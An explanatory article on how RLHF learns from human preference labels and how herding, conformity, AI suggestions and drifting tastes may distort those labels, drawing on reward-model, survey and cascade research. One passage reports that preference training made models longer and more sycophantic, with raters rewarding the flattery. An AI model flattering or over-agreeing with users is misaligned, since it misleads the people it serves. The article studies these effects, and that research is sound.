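# Learning from human feedback when raters' preferences are socially formed

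## How does a model learn from people's judgements, and where can other people's opinions enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgements of its answers. After its first stage of training, a model can continue almost any text plausibly, but that doesn't mean it answers questions well, and nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimise. People can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, though. So developers collect many of these judgements, fit a second model to predict them, and train the language model to write answers that the second model predicts people will like.

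The method treats each judgement as a report of what one person prefers. But people often take other people's choices into account when making their own, and raters of AI answers may do the same. They may know how others voted, guess what their employer wants, or have spent a year reading output from the chatbots they now rate. A *socially formed preference* is one that would have been different if the rater had seen or expected different choices by others, or had read different AI output. If many judgements in a training set reflect such preferences, it is not obvious what the model has learned from them.

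### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, and GPT-3 first learned to imitate sample answers, most of them to prompts that the contractors had made up themselves. Then came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the models and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair without a tie gives one *preference label*, a record that the rater chose this answer over that one. (A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of an AI answer ends up in training, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.)

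The researchers used the labels to train a *reward model*, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. After this training, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

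That last step ran for about 256,000 trial answers, scored by the reward model instead of the raters, so whatever had shaped the raters' labels shaped the training many times over. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new labels on the improved model's answers. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the field normally assumes the most useful labels are those on answers from the current family of models. Raters therefore spend much of their time on text that earlier labels have already influenced.

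Some newer methods leave out the separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, uses the labelled pairs to adjust the language model directly, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This changes little about where other people's opinions can enter. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters' judgements stand for, Coyne (2026) applies almost all of the analysis to these methods too, because they train on the same human data.

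### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two hang together. Usually it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference between them into the probability that a rater chooses A. If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. A gap of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A, and a gap of 2 gives about 88. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application in which people compared short clips of a system's behaviour, likens this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two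 players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 90 did, it is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. In practice, a pair rarely has a hundred labels. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost, so the reward model had to generalise across similar prompts and answers.

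### What the formula takes for granted

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the underlying assumption that each item has a hidden strength and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer who accepts this also assumes that each person has a preference between the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that combining people's labels recovers the true signal when they disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues doubt that there is always a preference to capture, since people often form one only when asked, from whatever considerations are salient then.

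Even raters with settled opinions may report something else, and their labels may then not be independent. The fitting procedure still counts each label as a separate observation. Suppose ten raters judge the same pair, and seven of them have a *private preference* for A, meaning that they would choose it with no information about others' choices and no AI suggestion on the screen. Ten independent labels then give a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. If two of the three dissenters learn how the vote is going and switch, the tally becomes nine to one and the fitted gap rises to about 2.2, although nobody's private preference has changed. Copying can also make the result look far more certain than it should. If nine raters repeat the first rater's choice, the ten labels carry only as much information as one.

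Engineers have dealt with a milder form of dependence between labels before. All the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking came from the same person at the same sitting. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together fixed this, which was possible only because the dataset showed which pairs belonged together. The usual record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, but not what the rater had seen or heard beforehand.

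The problem would not necessarily show up as a bad fit, either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the dataset instead of assuming that true scores exist. It shows that the target of Bradley–Terry training is the choice frequencies in the data, meaning the share of labels that favour A in each pair, however those labels came about. Where no set of scores can reproduce all the frequencies, the target is the set that comes closest by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Pairs that appear more often count for more. The best-known misfit is a cycle, in which most raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Herding, which means choosing as others choose or as one expects them to, need not produce cycles. If it pushes every rater towards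 the same popular answers, the labels could even fit the formula better than private ones would.

The formula also uses one score for everybody, because the function r depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the rater. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one. The fitted gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.4, the same as if every rater mildly preferred the short answer, though none of them does. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what goes into the single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture, and the influence of how the comparison was framed.

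How much this matters depends on how alike the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. But all the raters had passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so their tastes were probably fairly similar.

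### Four ways in for other people's opinions

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters' preferences reflected, among other things, the instructions, the people who gave those instructions and the setting of a paid job. Several processes can be at work in such a case, and they call for different evidence and different remedies.

The most obvious way for other people's opinions to enter is through *visible votes*. A rater who can see how others voted may follow them, either because the majority seems likely to be right or because disagreeing is uncomfortable.

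Other people's opinions can influence a rater even when their votes aren't shown. Paid raters often work under *expected checks*. Coyne describes two common ones, in which developers either compare the labels with their own "gold" labels or measure how well raters agree with one another. Both give a rater some reason to record the *perceived peer preference*, which is what the rater believes other raters, or the people who pay for the work, would choose. For instance, OpenAI applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' own comparisons when it picked the InstructGPT contractors.

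Whether a rater's guess about other people's views spoils a label depends on what the label is for. If raters are there only to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, which is one of the roles Coyne distinguishes, they should guess what the designers would think. If they are there as a sample of the public, with some authority of their own, guessing defeats the purpose. Some tasks explicitly ask for a guess, such as "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which is one of Coyne's examples. A socially formed label can therefore be what the developer asked for. It is a problem when the developer asks for private preferences, gets guesses about other people's preferences, and has no way of knowing.

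*AI suggestions* bring a model's opinion into the rating process when the screen shows a machine's verdict, score or draft beside the answers, or when the rater asks a chatbot for help.

*Changed tastes* may not be noticeable at the moment of rating. Someone who has read chatbot prose every day for two years may have come to like its length, cadence and bullet points, and would pick it over the alternatives without seeing anyone else's opinion. If the change lasts, it is *preference drift*. Such a rater honestly reports a private preference, but it is still socially formed, because the same person would have chosen differently if they had read different things.

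Which of these routes is open depends on where the labels come from. Companies buy labels from professional workforces. Public comparison sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) show visitors two answers and ask which is better. Researchers have also built datasets from forum upvotes, counting the higher-voted of two replies to a post as the preferred one. Apps collect thumbs up or down from users. Lambert points out that some developers train on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models. The entries below are based on the design of each source, and an open route may still have a small effect.

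| Source of labels | Visible votes | Expected checks | AI suggestions | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters working alone | Closed, if the interface hides other labels | Open | Open if the interface offers one or the rater consults a chatbot | Open |
| Public comparison sites | Closed for the pair itself; a public leaderboard may hint at favourites | Mostly closed: no employer grades the vote | Closed, unless the visitor consults another chatbot | Open |
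| Forum upvotes | Open: the tally is normally on the page | Mostly closed, though members may care what the forum thinks | Mostly closed | Open for votes since chatbots became common |
| Thumbs-up buttons in apps | Closed | Closed | Mostly closed | Open: the user is a regular reader of the model |

On a site like Arena, visitors bring their own prompts, so there are no earlier votes on those particular answers for them to see. The leaderboard can influence their votes only if they think they recognise a model by its style. Some paid raters do not work entirely alone. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, shared a chat room in which the researchers answered their questions. No redesign of the interface would remove the influence in the last column, because it happens before the rater starts work.

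Other people's opinions probably matter most when the two answers are hard to tell apart. Lambert reproduces a side-by-side choice from ChatGPT in which the two texts are very close in content. A rater has little basis for a private preference between them, so a small outside cue could plausibly decide the choice.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers no longer depend on people for every comparison. In mathematics, a program can often check which solution is correct, so nobody's opinion is needed. A short script can also check some requests about style, such as a demand that every sentence begin with the letter g. For much of the rest, developers can have another AI model make the comparisons, which avoids the expense of hiring people. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

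Developers still use human labels, however. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and synthetic data from other models among its training material. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data beside reinforcement-learning data in the later stages of training, as does Google's summary of Gemini's training data (2026). Google Cloud also lets business customers tune Gemini models on a small scale with pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, for subjective preferences that are hard to define in other ways (*About preference tuning for Gemini models*).

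Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore cannot look up what the raters saw or how anyone checked their work.

According to Lambert, developers use people's preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder. An AI judge can replace people in some of these comparisons. But if its makers also trained it on human labels, it may well pass on the tastes and guesses of earlier raters.

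## How stable are raters' preferences, and would quality checks notice if they were not?

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much more an outside cue matters when a rater has little preference of their own. Suppose a colleague's remark adds 0.5 to the gap between one rater's scores for answers A and B, in favor of A. If the gap was zero, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 62%. If A was already ahead by 3, the chance rises only from 95% to 97%. How much social influence can change the labels therefore depends on what share of them are near 50–50 choices rather than firm preferences.

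A rater who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday may just have been tired, so an unstable label isn't necessarily a socially formed one. Errors of that kind tend to cancel out over many labels, but errors caused by a shared cue that pushes many raters towards A do not.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering almost at random. Survey researchers call answers from people with no real opinion on the question *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, give the usual explanation that people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the distribution of answers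 changes dramatically.

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to consider pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they already had a complete ranking in mind, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order. In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argued that people often have no such ranking and put one together when asked. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*.

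A constructed preference still contains some information. Someone who likes both brevity and thoroughness may choose the short answer on one occasion and the long one on another, depending on which quality they notice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. A rater with a non-attitude has no underlying preference to recover. Social influence can affect both kinds of response, since another rater's vote could easily become one of the considerations a rater notices, or the only one.

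### Sorting unstable labels

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories of label, each with its own treatment.

| Category | What lies behind the label | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same item on different occasions | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the questions; interpret with caution |
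| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Similar answers across occasions and wordings | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's verdicts on several items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that none of these tests would detect a consistent misinterpretation. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". A rater who herds, always choosing what they think the majority prefers, will also pass every test as long as their idea of the majority stays the same.

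Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful it would be to answer prompts. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

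These figures depend heavily on how "similar" is defined. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. The threshold was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the person may have just liked one answer better. In 44 cases, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. The researchers examined only the inconsistent pairs at this stage, so these 44 cases don't show how often people rate the same answer inconsistently.

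The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, which is that it counts some consistent ratings as inconsistent. All 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt asks for something worse than the other. In their more detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a rater as consistent if they score the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Raters did so in 106 comparisons, which must be among the 240 that the headline figure treats as inconsistent. The other three pairs are a fairer test because their prompts ask for the same thing in different words. In 29% of the 281 comparisons from these pairs, the scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

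In one of the 44 strictly identical cases from PRISM, a rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the classification is weak evidence of what the raters were thinking. PRISM's raters also saw several answers at once, so a greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the answers beside it.

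Still, the more consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, so the inconsistency did not average out. One possible reason for the gap is that a rater whose scores are all near 100, the top of the scale, has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way would produce a better reward model.

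### Asking the same people again

A more direct test is to give people the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use personal information about their users, had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had first rated it "slightly better".

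Agreement of 68% is what we would expect if each rater had a usual favourite and picked it 80% of the time, since two independent choices would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true reliability may be somewhat higher, because participants could also answer "about the same" on their return, which is not a reversal. But they were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Agreement would probably have been lower for closer pairs. With only ten people, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though it goes in the expected direction.

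Changes over a longer time may reflect learning and not just noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored the same set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was moderate (weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rater seemed to have become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented their subjects, though this is only one person's result.

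*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants in September 2025, almost two years after the first study. The share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Although this greater exposure could have changed what participants wanted from AI, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences.

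That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the question invited agreement. Kirk and colleagues showed people their own earlier words and asked whether those words still held. People generally like to appear consistent, and a list of virtues such as honesty is hard to disown. When the researchers then asked participants to edit the text until it reflected their current views, 46.8% made changes. Their changes were mostly small, averaging 121 single-character edits per person. Only one of the 20 themes in the statements, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common. But participants started from the old text, and asking them to write a new statement without seeing it would have been a harder test. Also, only about a third of the original participants returned.

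*PRISM-X* also contains evidence of stability that doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. Kirk and colleagues had trained two versions of a small Llama model on the ratings from 2023. One learned from everybody's ratings, and the other also adapted to each individual. The returning participants compared answers from these two, the original model and a version with personal details in its prompt, without knowing which was which. They picked the individually adapted model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%, against 22.0% for the original. Ratings from 2023 therefore still helped somewhat to predict choices in 2025. Adapting to the individual added little, so most of what lasted was probably taste the participants shared.

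Even within a single session, people's answers depended partly on the method. After talking to all four models, they both scored and ranked them, and the highest-scoring model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. That is well above the 25% or so expected from guessing, but in nearly a third of trials the favourite changed with the form of the question, much as preferences between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets did.

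### What people ask for and what they reward

People sometimes reward traits they don't ask for. Kirk and colleagues found that training on the 2023 ratings made the models' answers longer, and that each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. Another AI model also scored the trained models as more specific, more sycophantic (flattering and agreeing too much) and more inclined to act as the user's friend. Participants rated answers with each of these traits higher, even after the researchers accounted for length.

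Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, directly compared what people said they valued with how they rated answers, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in the original PRISM study. Before their conversations, participants had said how much seven qualities mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. The survey did not ask about length, yet length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. When two answers to the same prompt differed by one standard deviation in length, the longer one scored 5.6 points higher on average, other things being equal. Lists and headings added about 2 points, and refusal language subtracted about 2. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so these results may not apply to a choice between one page and three.

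Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. When the measures were simple properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for informativeness, people who said a quality mattered to them did not, on average, reward these properties noticeably more than others did. But they did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants perceived as strong on that quality, so their statements had some connection to their behaviour at the level of general impressions. Concrete requests were better evidence about concrete features, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones.

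So although 92% endorsed their old statements, exposure to chatbots may still have changed people's tastes. A person may have wanted clear and honest answers in both 2023 and 2025, but now find a different kind of answer clear.

A handful of repeated judgements may also be too few to tell an absent preference from one that is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person rewarded each feature in one half of their conversations and compared this with the other half. The correlation averaged only 0.02, but simulations with stable differences built in produced similarly low correlations, because a typical participant had only six conversations. A statistical model fitted to all the conversations did find stable differences between people for several features, especially length.

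### Would raters notice a wrong label?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would object if somebody recorded the wrong choice, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original psychology experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, and participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

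Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some comparisons, they saw a new page with only the answer they had selected and were asked why it was better. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

The participants' written explanations were more mixed. In 21% of the swapped trials, the reasons fitted the answer on the page, as if the person had adopted it. In 34.5%, they fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. These participants may have been writing from memory without reading the page carefully, rather than defending a preference they never had. Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to assign to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, though some of them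 described it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment doesn't involve peer influence, since nobody learned what anyone else had chosen. The page gave participants false information about their own choice, which ordinary rating platforms do not do. Wu also did not have people repeat the comparison. Earlier studies found that people who had accepted a false choice between faces tended to stick to it later, but whether this happens with AI answers is unknown. The result is more useful as evidence that asking raters to explain a label is a poor way to find out whether they meant to give it. It is another reason to be careful with the 92% in *PRISM-X*, since people seem quite willing to go along with a preference when the screen presents it as theirs.

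Wu ran a similar test on 15 older language models acting as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, the next message stated in a calm tone that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. When the first reply gave no reasons, the rate rose significantly for four of the 15 models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a much stronger effect than false information. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This condition is the part of Wu's study that most resembles social influence, but it had no human participants.

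### Would the developer notice?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer raters chose. To examine how well this measure reveals bad labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on pairs with unaltered labels.

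Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller reward model (86 million parameters) by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and reversing 30% by 4.5. The *reward margin*, the average gap in score between the chosen and the rejected answer, shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

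The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters choose A over B, which gives a gap of about 2.2 between their scores. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, A loses 18 votes and gains 2, so the tally becomes 74 to 26 and the gap falls by more than half, to about 1.05. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, and A's still is, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change. In a real dataset it falls a little, because the order of the scores reverses by chance in some close pairs.

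The size of the gap matters once a developer uses the scores. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then judged the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, even though that model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Reversing labels also strengthened the link between an answer's length and its score. Because a reward model judged the picks, the result isn't direct evidence of what people would think of them.

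Which labels Wu reversed also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed the signal. It changed the smaller model's preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed the preferred answer in 23% of test pairs and left the signal largely intact. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. That may partly explain the difference, since training adjusts the scores more when the model can't yet separate two answers than when it already scores them far apart in the right order. But a reversed label on a clear case should lead to an even larger adjustment, so other factors probably contribute too.

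If the result carries over to other reward models, it is worrying, because raters are most likely to follow someone else on close calls. But social influence would probably not reverse every close call, and commercial reward models tend to be far larger than the two Wu trained, the larger of which tolerated about twice as many reversed labels as the smaller.

Herding could be harder to detect than Wu's random reversals, because copied labels tend to widen the gaps between scores, while random reversals narrow them. Accuracy may also rise if the test labels come from raters who had the same cue.

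Other common checks have similar limits. Attention checks identify careless raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistency among people who passed them. Agreement between raters does not show that each rater's judgements are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who judged how similar two AI answers were agreed rather poorly about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet individuals' judgements were highly stable when the same pairs came back in reversed order. The study measured judgements of similarity rather than preferences, but agreement and stability can presumably differ for preferences too. Herding would increase agreement between raters without making anyone's own preference more stable.

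Average preferences can be very reproducible even when individual raters waver. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97, which is good evidence that random errors had largely averaged out. But the reliability would have been just as high if all the raters had followed the same cue, because both halves would contain its effect.

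Wu found statistical tests that detect when as few as 10% of labels are reversed, but they compare the reward model with others trained on clean labels. A developer with a single set of labels has no such models for comparison. Detecting social influence this way would also require labels known to record private preferences.

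## What do cascade and conformity experiments show about ratings?

Researchers who study herding outside AI usually have a comparison group that judged the same items without seeing anyone else's choices, which AI developers lack. They can measure the influence of others' choices by comparing this group with people who saw them. These studies provide a good deal of evidence about why and when people follow each other, but only indirect evidence about preference labels, because nobody in them rated an AI answer and many of the tasks had a correct solution.

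### How a cascade starts

Two economics papers from 1992 explain how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying each other. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everybody knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A.

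The second person can infer the first person's hint, which cancels out her own. That leaves only the 51%, so she chooses A as well. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have chosen A whatever her hint was. He is therefore in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

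The second person made the best choice she could, but it left everyone behind her worse off. If she had followed her own hint, the third person would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality. People who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named the *information cascade* in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, each person sensibly copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence, so later choices add no information. In their simplest model, people choose between two options, A and B, and neither is favoured at first. Suppose A is better, and each person has a private hunch that is right with probability q = 0.7.

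The first person follows their hunch. The second person makes the same choice if their own hunch agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two hunches cancel out. If the first two choices differ, the third person follows their own hunch, and the process starts again. If the first two choices match, the third person copies them even if their own hunch disagrees.

The third person has reason to copy two matching choices against their own hunch, even though the second choice may have come from a coin toss. The second person goes along with a correct first choice 85% of the time (70% because their hunch agrees, and half of the remaining 30% by coin toss), but with a wrong one only 65% of the time. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first choice was right. Since the first choice and the third person's contrary hunch cancel out, this weak evidence leaves odds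 of 85 to 65, or a probability of about 57%, that the others are right. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied in any case, and so is in the same situation.

| After two people | Formula | With q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct cascade has begun | q(1 + q)/2 | 59.5% |
| A wrong cascade has begun | (1 − q)(2 − q)/2 | 19.5% |
| No cascade yet | q(1 − q) | 21% |

The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%, so nearly every sequence ends in a cascade. About 75% of cascades are correct (0.595/(0.595 + 0.195)), which is barely better than the 70% that one person achieves alone. A majority vote of three people who decide independently is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92%.

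If a hundred people choose in this way, all of them will choose the wrong option in almost one case in five. A unanimous vote from a hundred independent people would leave no doubt about which option is right, but a unanimous vote here justifies only 75% confidence.

A cascade is also easy to overturn because it rests on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a small amount of new public information can reverse the behaviour of everyone who comes later. They contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing deviants, which gets firmer the longer it lasts. The problem also disappears if people can see earlier hunches and not just earlier choices, because hunches keep accumulating and a long enough run of contrary ones changes people's behaviour.

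The 75% figure is for people who toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they followed their own hunch instead, each of the first two choices would reveal a real hunch, and a cascade would start once one option led by two such choices. The share of correct cascades would then be 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. However many people took part, that would be about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent people.

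### Cascades in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory test of cascades, by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt in 1997, used two urns with different mixtures of balls. The experimenters secretly picked one urn. Participants took turns looking at a ball from it and announcing which urn they thought it was, so everybody heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the order of the draws made copying sensible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and again found substantial cascades.

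People copy others somewhat less readily than they should to earn the most money, though. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and estimated how often each choice would have paid off. The average participant went against their own draw only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, even though any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

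Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue in a comment that Weizsäcker's analysis overstates the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the draws from how they turned out, whereas participants knew the true probabilities. Using the true probabilities and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that the turning point was a 61% chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When going against their own draw was the better bet, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them. When following it was the better bet, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93%.

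Both analyses find that people give too much weight to their own evidence, but in the later one this does them little harm. It also helps the people who choose after them, as Banerjee's argument would predict. In the example with q = 0.7, a third person with a contrary hunch is only 57% sure that the first two are right, which would not be enough to sway a typical participant. But if everyone knows that others stick to their hunches in close cases, two matching choices are stronger evidence, and the third person can be 70% sure. Most people would probably then copy. Such stubbornness would therefore delay cascades and make more of them correct, but would not prevent them.

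These results come from a game in which the same urn is the correct answer for every participant, and each participant knows exactly how reliable a draw is. A person's liking for a poem is neither right nor wrong in that sense. Cascade theory applies to taste only to the extent that people treat others' choices as evidence about what they themselves would enjoy.

### Giving way to a group

People also go along with others when they can see for themselves that the others are wrong. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed participants a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant had to answer aloud. *Conformity* means changing one's stated judgement towards a group's, whatever the reason.

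In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard separated two reasons for conforming that Asch's set-up had mixed together. *Informational influence* is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, which also drives information cascades. *Normative influence* is conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. Either can occur without the other, because a person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to agree.

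Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on two series of line judgements, which included 24 trials where the group was wrong. Participants who sat face to face with the group made an average of 7.1 errors by following it. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed what the others had supposedly chosen, made 5.9. The reduction suggests that some of the conformity depended on being identifiable. However, the remaining errors weren't necessarily due to informational influence, because many participants hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous.

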